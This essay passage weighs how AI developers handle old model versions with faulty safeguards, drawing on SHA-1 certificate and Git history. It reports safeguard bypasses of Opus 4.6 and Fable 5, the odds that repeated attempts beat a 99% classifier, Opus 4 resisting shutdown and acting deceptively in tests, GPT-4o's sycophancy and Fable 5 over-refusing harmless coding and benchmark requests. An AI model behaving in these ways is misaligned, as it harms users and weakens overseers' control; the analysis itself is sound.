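That is a good argument against an emergency shutdown. Sexual text between fictional adults is far less dangerous than instructions for a weapon, and cutting off millions of daily requests overnight could easily do more harm than the fault. It is less convincing as an argument against any date, partly because some users are children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Begeek adds that a new Colorado law requires companies that run conversational AI to stop it from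 producing explicit sexual content for users they know to be minors. A safeguard that is easy to get around could make it harder for a company to show that it had taken every feasible step.

The improvement in safeguards with each release supports a cutoff more than it answers the complaint. Better safeguards in Opus 5 don't protect anyone from Opus 4.6 as long as customers can still choose it. The more a developer relies on new releases to fix faults, the more important the retirement dates of its old models become.

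Anthropic lists 5 February 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.6, and Google Cloud gives the same date for its copy. That is more than five months after the reports. If Anthropic had announced the retirement on 23 August with its usual 60 days' notice, it could have retired the model on 22 October. Doing so would have broken its "not sooner than" commitment, which customers would have resented. The model was still listed as active on 3 December, so retiring it on 5 February with the usual notice would require an announcement within days.

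Anthropic formally retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available because users loved it and researchers found it particularly interesting. Anthropic says that it would ideally keep every model available, and that the main obstacle is cost, which rises roughly in line with the number of models it runs. Opus 3 was one of the models that failed in August, after its retirement date, so a firm cutoff only works if the developer stops offering the model on that date.

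### What a date adds to a warning

Chrome showed its SHA-1 warnings to site visitors, who were the likely victims of a forged certificate and had good reason to avoid one. A warning about Opus 4.6 would often reach users who want forbidden material. Learning that this version provides it would not deter them and might lead them to seek it out. Warning a business that built a product on the model makes more sense, but the business pays to migrate, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. A cutoff does not depend on users or businesses choosing well, so in this respect the case for a firm date is probably stronger for models than it was for certificates.

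A cutoff date can also make warnings more effective. Chrome reserved its most severe warnings for certificates that expired after the cutoff. Without the cutoff, a site owner could have treated the yellow warning triangle as a permanent nuisance. A developer that marks a model version as "legacy" without giving an end date relies on the label alone.

Sending an old version's requests to a newer one, as Google does with Gemini, moves every customer off the faulty version on the cutoff date, including those who ignored every email. But Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) calls a silent switch "a worse deal than a shutdown". Requests fail at once after a shutdown, and the customer knows why. After a switch, most requests still succeed, but the answers come from a different model at a different price, and the customer may not notice until something goes wrong.

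Firerun, a news site for app developers, also says that a cutoff is most likely to catch out mobile apps with the model name written into their code. A company can change the name on its own servers in one update, but these apps will keep requesting the old version until each user installs a new copy. They are the closest equivalent to the old devices in Vik's argument, and even a well-publicised date can arrive too early for them.

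A date also loses force if customers expect it to move. In September 2025 OpenAI told customers that it would remove some voice models in six months, but it removed them after almost eight. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* recorded new retirement dates for a group of Gemini models in September 2026. Google said the same month that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", but deprecated two of them about six weeks later. Customers may reasonably wait if they see dates slip, and may stop planning around dates that can arrive early. Wilson's flexibility had the same drawback, because a CA that knew the exact day did not matter had less reason to hurry its customers.

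When a developer announces a retirement date because of a fault, people who want to misuse the model learn which version to use and how long they have. Browser makers did not have this worry with SHA-1, since researchers had published its weaknesses years earlier. A developer could withhold the reason, but customers would then assume the retirement was routine and might ask for the usual extension. After August 2026 there was little left to conceal about Opus 4.6, because the press had already named the version and described how to get around its safeguards.

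## The case for keeping the old version for those who cannot move

Some people cannot meet a cutoff date however much notice they get. Their device may be too old to update, or another company may control it. For them, a cutoff removes a service without giving them a safer one. Those who want to keep an old version running for this group usually agree that everyone else should move, so the dispute is about how to limit the exception.

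### Legacy Verified certificates

Facebook and Cloudflare proposed LV certificates in December 2015, three weeks before SHA-1 issuance was due to end. Cloudflare delivers web pages for many other companies' sites, so it could observe a broad sample of the world's browsers. Under the proposal, a website would send a SHA-256 certificate to any browser that could read one and a SHA-1 certificate to the rest.

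Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, explained in *SHA-1 Deprecation* that this had been less of a problem when browsers dropped MD5, because even very old browsers already supported its replacement, SHA-1. SHA-256 was less widely supported. Windows XP without the third service pack lacked it, as did many Android phones less than five years old.

Cloudflare's figure of 1.69% came from several weeks of tests on its network. With more than 2.2 billion visitors a month, Prince estimated that over 37 million people would be affected. Facebook's full range was 3% to 7%, according to The Register (2015). SecurityWeek's *Twitter Backs Proposal for Delaying SHA-1's Sunset* reported that Twitter soon backed the proposal and said 3% to 6% of its users had affected devices.

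These people were concentrated in poorer countries. Cloudflare's figure was 6.08% in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen, but only 0.74% in the United States and under 1% throughout western Europe. Twitter's security chief, Michael Coates, argued that many of them could not afford a new device. They would have to use unencrypted connections, which others can easily monitor, or lose access to sites that offered only encrypted ones. A SHA-1 certificate was weak, but nobody had yet forged one, and the alternative for these users was often no encryption.

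Updating the browser was not always possible either. Mozilla had moved its own website to a SHA-256 certificate earlier in 2015, and downloads of Firefox fell because people with old browsers could no longer open the download page.

Legacy Verified, or LV, was to be a new class of certificate for websites that used this arrangement. Neither company was a member of the CA/Browser Forum, so Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert, a CA, circulated their draft on 18 December. It had four main safeguards:

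- A website could send an LV certificate only to browsers that it reasonably believed could not handle a modern one.
- CAs would put more random digits in each certificate's serial number. An attacker who prepares a collision has to predict exactly what the CA will sign, and a random number makes that much harder.
- Every LV certificate would expire by 31 March 2019.
- Websites would stop using LV certificates if someone found a way to make modern browsers accept them and nobody could fix it.

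Members of the Forum doubted that these safeguards were strong enough. Mill (2015), in *LV Certificates*, asked whether the proposers expected the affected countries to be ready by March 2019 or had simply added the 39-month maximum certificate lifetime to the start date. The dates fit the second explanation exactly. Mill also objected that the draft relied on an informal understanding between CAs and their customers to keep LV certificates away from modern browsers, and did not require CAs to revoke the certificates if the arrangement failed.

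Others besides Vik questioned the need for the exception. Bowen (2015), of Amazon, asked Facebook and Cloudflare in *LV Certificates* which browsers and operating systems their figures included. Abalea (2015), in *LV Certificates*, pointed out that devices this old also relied on outdated encryption with many known weaknesses. An LV certificate would therefore have protected their owners much less than the word "encrypted" suggested.

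The Forum never adopted the proposal. An industry group of CAs, now the PKI Consortium, predicted this in January 2016 in *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016?* (2016), because no browser or operating system maker appeared to support the proposal. The group also expected little disruption. It reported that 84.1% of the 200,000 most popular sites already supported SHA-256, and that people with old copies of Windows had coped by installing Firefox or another browser that could open those sites.

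### Facebook's result a year later

Websites could still use SHA-1 for old browsers after the rejection of LV certificates, because ordinary SHA-1 certificates issued in 2015 worked until they expired. Prince advised website owners to get one while they could. Facebook kept sending SHA-1 certificates to old browsers for most of 2016.

Late that year, Facebook announced that it no longer needed SHA-1 certificates. SecurityWeek's *Facebook Ready to Retire SHA-1* quoted Wojciech Wojtyniak, a Facebook engineer, who said the company had served no SHA-1 traffic since early November and that "there has been no measurable impact". Facebook planned to revoke its remaining certificates of this type.

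This is the closest thing to a test of the 2015 forecast, and it is evidence against a large group of people still being stranded by the end of 2016. The forecast may still have been right when Facebook made it. Over the next eleven months, some people presumably replaced old phones, and others changed browsers because so many other sites no longer worked. Wojtyniak also did not say what Facebook had measured, and on a service with more than a billion users, many thousands could lose access without visibly changing the totals.

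Supporters of the exception could say that Facebook's fallback gave people the extra year they needed. If so, a year was enough, at least for Facebook, but LV certificates could have remained in use until March 2019, more than two years after the company found it could do without SHA-1.

### Payment terminals

The exceptions browser makers granted were for card payment terminals. These devices do not run browsers, but many manufacturers had copied browsers' root stores into them, so the servers that processed the payments needed certificates from public CAs and were subject to rules written for websites.

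Symantec first sought a general exception. According to CIO's *Mozilla mulls early cutoff for SHA-1 digital certificates*, it proposed in 2015 to let CAs issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 to accommodate a very small number of very large customers. Entrust, Microsoft and Trend Micro endorsed the motion, but the CA/Browser Forum dropped it after researchers published a cheaper attack on SHA-1. After that, each company had to argue for its own exception.

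Worldpay, a large payment processor, was the first to ask for an exception. Part of its business had failed to renew nine SHA-1 certificates by the end of 2015, and it needed new ones before 28 February 2016. Gervase Markham of Mozilla posted the request to a public mailing list on 23 February. According to Markham (2016), *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, about 200,000 terminals connected to the affected servers. Worldpay could keep about 90% of them working by using a root key that browsers no longer trusted. The rest did not have that key, so at least 10,000 terminals would stop taking payments.

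Andrew Ayer opposed the request because an exception would suggest to other companies that they did not have to take deadlines seriously. He noted that Worldpay had revenue of £3.6 billion in 2014 and could send merchants manual card imprinters. Eric Mill, who had also criticised the LV draft, thought Worldpay should buy new terminals for every affected customer. David Ross objected to "accommodating negligence" and wanted any exception to last no more than 60 days.

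Markham answered that a refusal would mostly harm the merchants, who had done nothing wrong. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro said that companies make forgivable mistakes, and pointed out that Worldpay could have had certificates for the whole of 2016, with no special conditions, if it had applied in December. Tim Hollebeek explained that an emergency update was unrealistic because older terminals generally could not receive one remotely, and terminal vendors had told him that they could reach perhaps a quarter of their newer models at most.

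Mozilla agreed to the exception the next day, on strict conditions. Symantec could issue certificates for only seven named servers. Each certificate could last at most 90 days, none could run past 31 December 2016, and each serial number had to contain at least 80 random bits. Symantec had to publish every certificate in a public log, and its auditor had to confirm that there were no others. Any renewal needed a public request two weeks ahead. Mozilla said publicly that the decision applied only to its own root store, so other browser makers could still treat the certificates as a breach of the rules.

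Worldpay was not the only company to request an exception, and in June 2016 Google suggested a standard procedure for such requests. Whalley (2016), in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*, said that it would give browser makers the details they needed to judge the risk, without guaranteeing approval. Nick Lamb, a participant on Mozilla's mailing list, later explained in *SHA-1 exception First Data* (Lamb, 2016) how the procedure made an attack unlikely. The CA wrote the certificate itself, rather than accept a file that an attacker might have prepared, and published it before signing so that experts had time to examine it for traces of a collision. If they were suspicious, they could ask for a small change, which would ruin the attacker's preparation. Lamb thought each exception carried very little risk as long as there were only a few.

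The second applicant was TSYS, another payment processor. Its *SHA-1 Exception Request to CA/Browser Forum c/o Symantec* (2016) says that TSYS had cut the number of devices and applications that depended on SHA-1 from 300,000 in January to 60,000. Some of the remaining terminals had too little memory for the update, so their owners would have to buy new ones. Symantec had announced its move to SHA-2 in April 2014, but TSYS did not send a bulletin to all its clients until December 2015.

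TSYS asked for eight certificates and said it would finish on 9 February 2017. Spann (2016) records in *SHA-1 exception application status* that Apple, Google and Microsoft all approved the request on 29 July. Under the procedure, no exceptional certificate could run past the end of 2016, but the TSYS certificates ran 40 days longer. Markham later attributed this to an oversight, but Dean Coclin of Symantec insisted that the browser makers had discussed and approved the date.

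Those 40 days caused trouble when a third processor, First Data, applied in September 2016. It reported that 300,000 clients, about a quarter of its total, were still not ready. Its answers to the browser makers appear in *SHA-1 exception request* (Coclin, 2016). First Data had told clients to be ready by 30 June, then moved the date to 1 August because several large merchants and banks wanted more time. It checked how many had complied only after the second date had passed. It wanted certificates valid until 15 March 2017, and Symantec cited the earlier exception as a precedent.

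Mozilla gave First Data only until 31 December. In *SHA-1 exception request*, Markham (2016) accepted that a longer certificate might be no riskier to issue, but worried about fairness to other companies and about moral hazard, the danger that rescuing one company will make others less careful. When Symantec offered to issue longer certificates and revoke them at the end of the year, Ryan Sleevi of Google refused. In a message that Coclin later answered, Sleevi wrote that the browser makers had agreed the procedure in advance so that they would not have to make this kind of judgement under pressure.

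In early October, Lamb predicted that First Data would ask for another extension. Coclin replied that there would be no more requests and that First Data understood this. Ten weeks later, First Data asked for an extension to 9 February 2017, the same date TSYS had received. First Data (2016) said that about 10% of the merchants on its affected systems would be unable to take payments after 31 December. Most were small family businesses in the busiest weeks of their year, and many software vendors and banks had frozen changes to their systems until mid-January. First Data also complained that browser makers were giving TSYS an unfair advantage.

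Mozilla refused. Markham argued in *Posted on behalf of customer* (2016) that another extension would be unfair to the processors that had done the work on time, and doubted that merchants who had ignored months of warnings would act by February. First Data had planned to switch its servers to SHA-256 for short periods from October, so that merchants with old terminals would notice a brief failure in time to fix it. Markham said the company had not done this aggressively enough, and that merchants would soon have asked why if payments had failed for five minutes in every hour. On 20 December he confirmed that Mozilla saw no significant new information and would not change its decision.

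The extensions did give people time to move. First Data's unready share fell from about 25% to about 10% in three months, although it may not have calculated the two figures in the same way. But companies used each exception to argue for the next one. After one company received 40 days, which a browser maker called a mistake, a competitor thought it deserved the same amount of time.

### Keeping a key until the risk grows

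Payment systems had come up earlier in the dispute over 1024-bit RSA, where some CAs wanted an exception with no end date. In Wilson's Mozilla bug report, *Remove or turn off trust bits for 1024-bit root certs*, Bruce Morton of Entrust wrote in 2013 that the company would prefer to keep its 1024-bit root key active "until the risk to 1024-bit RSA was greater", though it accepted the removal. Rick Andrews of Symantec agreed with Morton and called Mozilla's deadline of early 2014 arbitrary.

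Andrews explained that customers had built Symantec's root keys into payment systems and mobile apps, usually without telling the company. Symantec now had to find these customers and ask whether removing a key would affect them. Kathleen Wilson, who managed Mozilla's root store, asked why customers who did not use a browser would care which keys Firefox trusted. Andrews conceded that they would not, but said Symantec did not know which customers used a browser.

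Wilson agreed to discuss more time for particular keys but would not delay the others. Waiting for the risk to grow would have worked only if someone noticed the growth in time, and attackers who can factor a key have every reason to hide it. By inference, a developer that keeps a faulty model until the harm becomes serious has a similar problem, because people who exploit the fault seldom report it.

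### GPT-4o

The best-known exception for an AI model was the return of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later acknowledged that it had released the update because other tests looked good, even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

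OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested on Reddit and elsewhere, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, some of these subscribers had told OpenAI they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmer style.

Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Seven more lawsuits in November accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and please users. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the teenager's death, but it had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

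OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time for good. It said most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety. The figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, since only paying subscribers could select it. Until 3 April, business customers could still use it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

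GPT-4o stayed available longer through OpenAI's API than in its app. OpenAI shut down the "chatgpt-4o-latest" snapshot on 17 February but scheduled the original May 2024 snapshot's shutdown for 23 October 2026, and several audio models from the same family are due to run until 20 January 2027. Other companies could therefore keep offering a version of GPT-4o in their own apps for eight months after OpenAI removed it from its app.

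The case for bringing back GPT-4o was weaker in one important way than the case for LV certificates. Without SHA-1, someone with an old phone might have had no encryption, while a ChatGPT subscriber without GPT-4o still had a newer model in the same app. Losing a familiar model can be painful, and some people needed time to adapt their work. But most subscribers could move and did not want to, and those most attached to the model may also have been the most vulnerable to its tendency to agree with them.

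Some companies that have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own examples, have a better claim that they cannot move. Their customised version stops working when OpenAI retires the model it is based on. They can usually repeat the training on a newer model, but OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new training on it. If OpenAI retires a company's base model after that date, the company will have to find another supplier or do without its customised version.

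### Preserving weights and keeping a version on sale

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* cites the losses to users and researchers, among other reasons. The reason it calls most speculative is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

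Another reason to keep old versions is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered no ethical option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that promising a gentler form of retirement will give future models less reason to behave this way, but it has not shown that the promise has this effect.

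Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. It asked the company to make the interviews standard and to give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both.

Preserving a model's weights is different from keeping the model on sale. A stored model answers no requests, so nobody can exploit its faulty safeguard. Storage also makes a cutoff easier to defend, because the developer can bring the model back if retiring it was a mistake. But storage doesn't help a customer whose product has stopped working. Anthropic said only that it was exploring whether to keep selected models available to the public after retirement, and has since done so with Opus 3.

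Researchers fall somewhere between the two. They need a working model, but they are few and the developer can identify them, so it could give them access to a version with a known fault without offering it to everyone else.

### Owners, conditions and end dates

In each exception that browser makers granted, a named company was responsible for moving its customers off SHA-1, the certificates came with conditions that reduced the risk, and everyone knew when they would expire. The table applies the same three tests to the other exceptions, including those that CAs or websites requested but did not get.

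| Exception | Who had to complete the move | Conditions to limit the risk | End date at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LV certificates (not adopted) | Owners of old devices | Old browsers only; random serial numbers | 31 March 2019 |
| Worldpay | Worldpay | Seven named servers; 90-day certificates; public log | 31 December 2016 |
| TSYS | TSYS | Four named servers; public review before signing | 9 February 2017 |
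| First Data | First Data | Named servers; public review before signing | 31 December 2016 |
| 1024-bit root keys (Entrust's preference) | The CA | None | None |
| GPT-4o for ChatGPT subscribers | Nobody in particular | None beyond a paid subscription | None |
| GPT-4o for business customers | The business | Custom GPTs only | 3 April 2026 |
| OpenAI models on dedicated capacity | The customer | None published | None published |

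A serious weakness in the LV proposal was that neither Facebook nor the CA owned the old phones or could replace them. Facebook could only choose which certificate to send them. Worldpay and First Data did not own all the terminals either, but they had contracts with the businesses that served the merchants, and could send out new equipment or cut off the old.

OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which customers have to request from the sales team, comes closest to a standing exception for AI models. This arrangement suits an ordinary retirement, where the customer can pay for the computing power. It is a poor way to decide who may keep a model with a faulty safeguard, because the companies that can pay are not necessarily the ones that cannot move, and the fee does not compensate anyone the model harms.

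A developer could borrow conditions from the payment exceptions and keep the old version only for named customers who had shown why they could not move. Each customer would have to commit to a date for moving, and the developer would publish the list of customers. Access would lapse every 90 days unless the customer reapplied. Such limits might work better for models than for certificates, because only customers the developer admits can use a hosted model. A forged SHA-1 certificate could be used to deceive anyone whose software still accepted SHA-1, even people with no connection to Worldpay.

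The risk would depend largely on how those customers used the model. An insurer that uses an old version to sort its own claims forms gives outsiders little chance to exploit the fault. If a company runs a public chatbot on the same version, anyone who can open the chatbot can try to exploit it, because the company passes users' messages to the model.

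## The case for repairing the safeguard and keeping the version

Neither a cutoff nor an exception fixes the fault in the old version, and some people would rather fix it. Customers could then keep the model they had tested, and everyone else would get some protection without waiting for those customers to switch versions.

Engineers twice found ways to make SHA-1 safer to use. They could not redesign the function without changing every fingerprint it produced, so they added protection around it. A developer seems to be doing something similar when it leaves a model's weights unchanged and improves the classifier around them.

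### Serial numbers that an attacker cannot predict

SHA-1 processes a file in order, in small blocks, and the result of each block feeds into the next. To create a collision, an attacker computes blocks that bring two different files to the same result. Those blocks work only after the exact beginnings the attacker prepared, so changing a single earlier digit almost certainly breaks the collision.

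The CA chooses a certificate's serial number, which appears near the start of the certificate, before the public key. If a CA numbers its certificates in order, an attacker can estimate the next number, prepare two certificates with the same hash and request one of them at the right moment. A random serial number forces the attacker to guess, and the 80 random bits that Mozilla required for Worldpay's certificates allow 2^80 possibilities, about 1.2 million billion billion.

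The attacker learns the real serial number only after the CA has signed the certificate. The attacker would then need a second file that matches the fingerprint of an existing one. Cryptographers call this a second-preimage attack, and it is far harder than creating two matching files from scratch. According to SecurityWeek, the random serial numbers were one of Twitter's reasons for supporting LV certificates.

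This protection depends on the CA, because a browser cannot tell from a single certificate whether its serial number was random. The protection also works only if an honest party adds something unpredictable before signing. It does not stop an attacker who writes the whole file, and contributors to software projects routinely write whole files.

### Collision detection in Git

Git is a program that developers use to record changes to software, and GitHub is a website where they store and share those records. Git names every file and every recorded change, or commit, by its SHA-1 fingerprint. Each commit also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on the project's whole history.

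Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, explains how an attacker could exploit a SHA-1 collision in Git. As with certificates, the attacker would prepare two files with the same hash, contribute the harmless one, and swap in the malicious one after gaining people's trust. Chacon estimates that a collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

The known attacks leave traces. Git Rev News' *Edition 25* (2017) reported that the researchers who revealed the first collision in February 2017 published code to detect such attacks at the same time. Within weeks, GitHub was checking all the Git content it received and rejecting any that showed signs of an attack. Vice's *GitHub uses broken encryption but it has a plan* quoted the company as saying that the attack leaves "a pattern in the bytes". The check needs only one of the two colliding files,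 so GitHub can reject the harmless one before the attacker can swap it.

Git adopted a version of SHA-1 with this check in version 2.13.0. Ordinary files kept the same fingerprints, so nobody had to convert a project.

The coverage of a check like this depends on what it looks for. In a comment on LWN (2017), a news site about free software, one reader criticised developers of Subversion, a rival to Git, for a quick fix that recognised only the one published collision. The researchers' tool looked for the type of attack, and earlier versions of it had existed for years before anyone produced a collision. The reader recommended the tool for anyone who could not stop using SHA-1, and called the risk of rejecting a harmless file "minuscule".

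The check has held up so far. In 2022 a Git developer wrote on the project's mailing list that they knew of no viable collision against the protected version. Another, brian m. carlson, agreed but pointed out that the protected version was extremely slow and that Git still could not store some data. For example, a researcher with a legitimate reason to keep the two colliding files in a Git project cannot do so.

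Git's developers never considered this a permanent solution. The Git project's plan for replacing SHA-1 describes the function as "still weak" and warns that future attacks may have no workable defence. The project chose SHA-256 as the replacement in late 2018, and Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since 2020.

The hard part is exchanging work between SHA-1 and SHA-256 projects. Corbet (2025) reported in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* that carlson had done almost all of the SHA-256 work. In October 2025, carlson estimated that making the two kinds of project compatible would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were finished. Hosting companies also have work to do. Taylor gave the example in *When should we release Git 3.0?* of database columns built for SHA-1's 40-character fingerprints, while SHA-256 fingerprints have 64 characters.

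As of September 2026, Git still used SHA-1 by default, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*. GitHub and Bitbucket did not support SHA-256 projects, and GitLab's support was experimental. The Git project plans to make SHA-256 the default for new projects in version 3.0, and existing projects will be able to stay on SHA-1. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reported on 2 December that the first preview of Git 2.98 was out and that, according to its release notes, 2.98 is the third-last release before 3.0.

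Chacon expects the change to take everyone a great deal of time and have almost no practical value. That may be right if the check keeps working. But almost ten years after the first collision, every project on GitHub still depends on the check, and people are still working on it. Nesbitt also reported that Git for Windows had added an optional, faster version of the check.

The repair probably made this delay easier to accept, although the shortage of people willing to do the work would have slowed the move anyway. Corbet noted that some Git developers wanted to set a date for the switch mainly to pressure the hosting sites. Browser makers made the same argument for a cutoff.

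GitHub has been less patient where a replacement is already common. In *Sunsetting SHA-1 in HTTPS on GitHub*, GitHub (2026) announced that it would stop using SHA-1 in encrypted connections to its website. It planned to switch SHA-1 off temporarily on 14 July so that anyone with outdated software would notice. First Data had tried the same approach with its payment terminals in 2016.

### The suspension of Fable 5

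The best-documented repair of an AI safeguard took place in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied to a model.

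Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June.

The next day, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had a script sending Fable 5 a request every minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59pm. The error message advised using Claude Opus 4.8, an older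 model.

According to *Fable's return and fallout*, this was the first time government action had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model. The suspension was also far more abrupt than any retirement on the companies' published lists, except Google's instant switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which left customers with a working model.

Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion to the fault. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

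At least one outside expert agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and said Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended". In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software would normally ask an AI.

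Officials evidently saw more danger, but the Amazon report may not have been their only reason. Nolan also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access and broader fears about cyberattacks. In an Axios passage that Willison quotes, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak (trick past their safeguards), the outcome might depend on the company's attitude. This weakens Fable 5's return as evidence about the repair, because a better relationship with the government may have mattered as much as a better classifier.

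### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. It says the model may still give information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

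The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

The 99% figure measures success against one technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for techniques that nobody has reported yet. In that respect, the new classifier may be closer to Subversion's fix than to Git's. The company expects people to find more ways around its safeguards and plans to keep updating its classifiers. It also relies on other defences, such as training the model to refuse and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards.

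Even against a known technique, 99% is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, which reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a developer can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier. Willison wrote in 2025 that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, raising the same concern about a different Anthropic test.

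Git's check has no such weakness against the attacks it recognises, because it gives the same result for a file every time. Requests to a model can take endless forms, and the line between harmful and harmless requests is much less clear.

For that reason, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A person who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only material that is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and had already made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's. It acknowledges that the new classifier blocks even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

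Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability described in the Amazon report without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking that the fixes worked. If she is right, the repair made the model less useful to people who secure software and did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from weaker models.

The original safeguards had already caused trouble for legitimate users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it sent 100% of the questions to Opus 4.8.

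A company that moves to a new version does most of the work once. If it stays on the old version and the repair includes a classifier that blocks some of the company's harmless requests, it has to deal with those failures for as long as it uses that version. It may also be unable to predict which requests will fail.

Customers who have pinned a version have the most to lose from an unannounced repair. People had already reacted badly to hidden changes in Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that the company had dropped a policy of secretly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic tells users when the new cybersecurity classifier has blocked a request.

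### Which faults a classifier can fix

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 without changing its weights because the fault was in what the safeguards let through. Mythos 5 shows this, since it has the same underlying model and Anthropic intended its partners to use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic needed to control who could use the model's cybersecurity ability in Fable 5, and a classifier on its own servers could do so. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the classifier before the repair, warned that its results might not hold later because Anthropic could adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model.

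Classifiers can also be quick to update. In a 2025 paper that Willison quotes, Anthropic described a method that starts with written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. A model uses the rules to generate training examples, and the developer trains the classifier on them. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and repeat the process, which takes far less work than retraining the main model. Anthropic can also use updates to relax a safeguard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company wants better classifiers partly so that more medical researchers can use the model.

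But repairing the safeguard leaves the dangerous ability in the weights. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. If a classifier fails, whatever it was blocking becomes available again.

A classifier is much less useful when the fault is in how the model tends to behave. With the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, a classifier could have blocked the worst answers but not supplied better ones, and blocking every answer that was slightly too agreeable would have left users with very few answers.

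Anthropic found a fault of this kind while training Claude Opus 4. An early version sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in Anthropic's own published research, probably because it had trained on transcripts from that research. Anthropic added training examples with better responses, which largely but not completely removed the behaviour. It could do this because it had not yet released the model. Once a version is on sale, training it further means releasing a successor, which customers would have to test and switch to even if it were very close to the old version.

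A classifier also has to screen every request. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and said it would restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's as quickly as possible. A developer that sells a version through several companies has to make sure each one has the repair. If the developer gives some customers access with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, a repair to the public version may not reach them.

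Such a repair can't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Git has a similar gap, because its protection is part of the program and versions older than 2.13.0 lack it. GitHub covers part of that gap by checking files on its own servers, whatever version of Git the sender uses. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same for its customers, but not for people who run the model themselves.

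### Repairing older versions

Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so the case does not show whether a developer would also repair the safeguard on a version it was about to replace. There is often little technical obstacle to doing so, because a classifier reads requests and answers, which look much the same from one version to the next.

Anthropic's tests for the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 offer some support. They measured how often models operating a computer resisted hidden instructions, for example in a web page. Extra safeguards around Opus 4 raised its score from 71% to 89%. The same kind of protection raised the score of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, from 74% to 88%. The older model improved almost as much as the new one, at least in this test.

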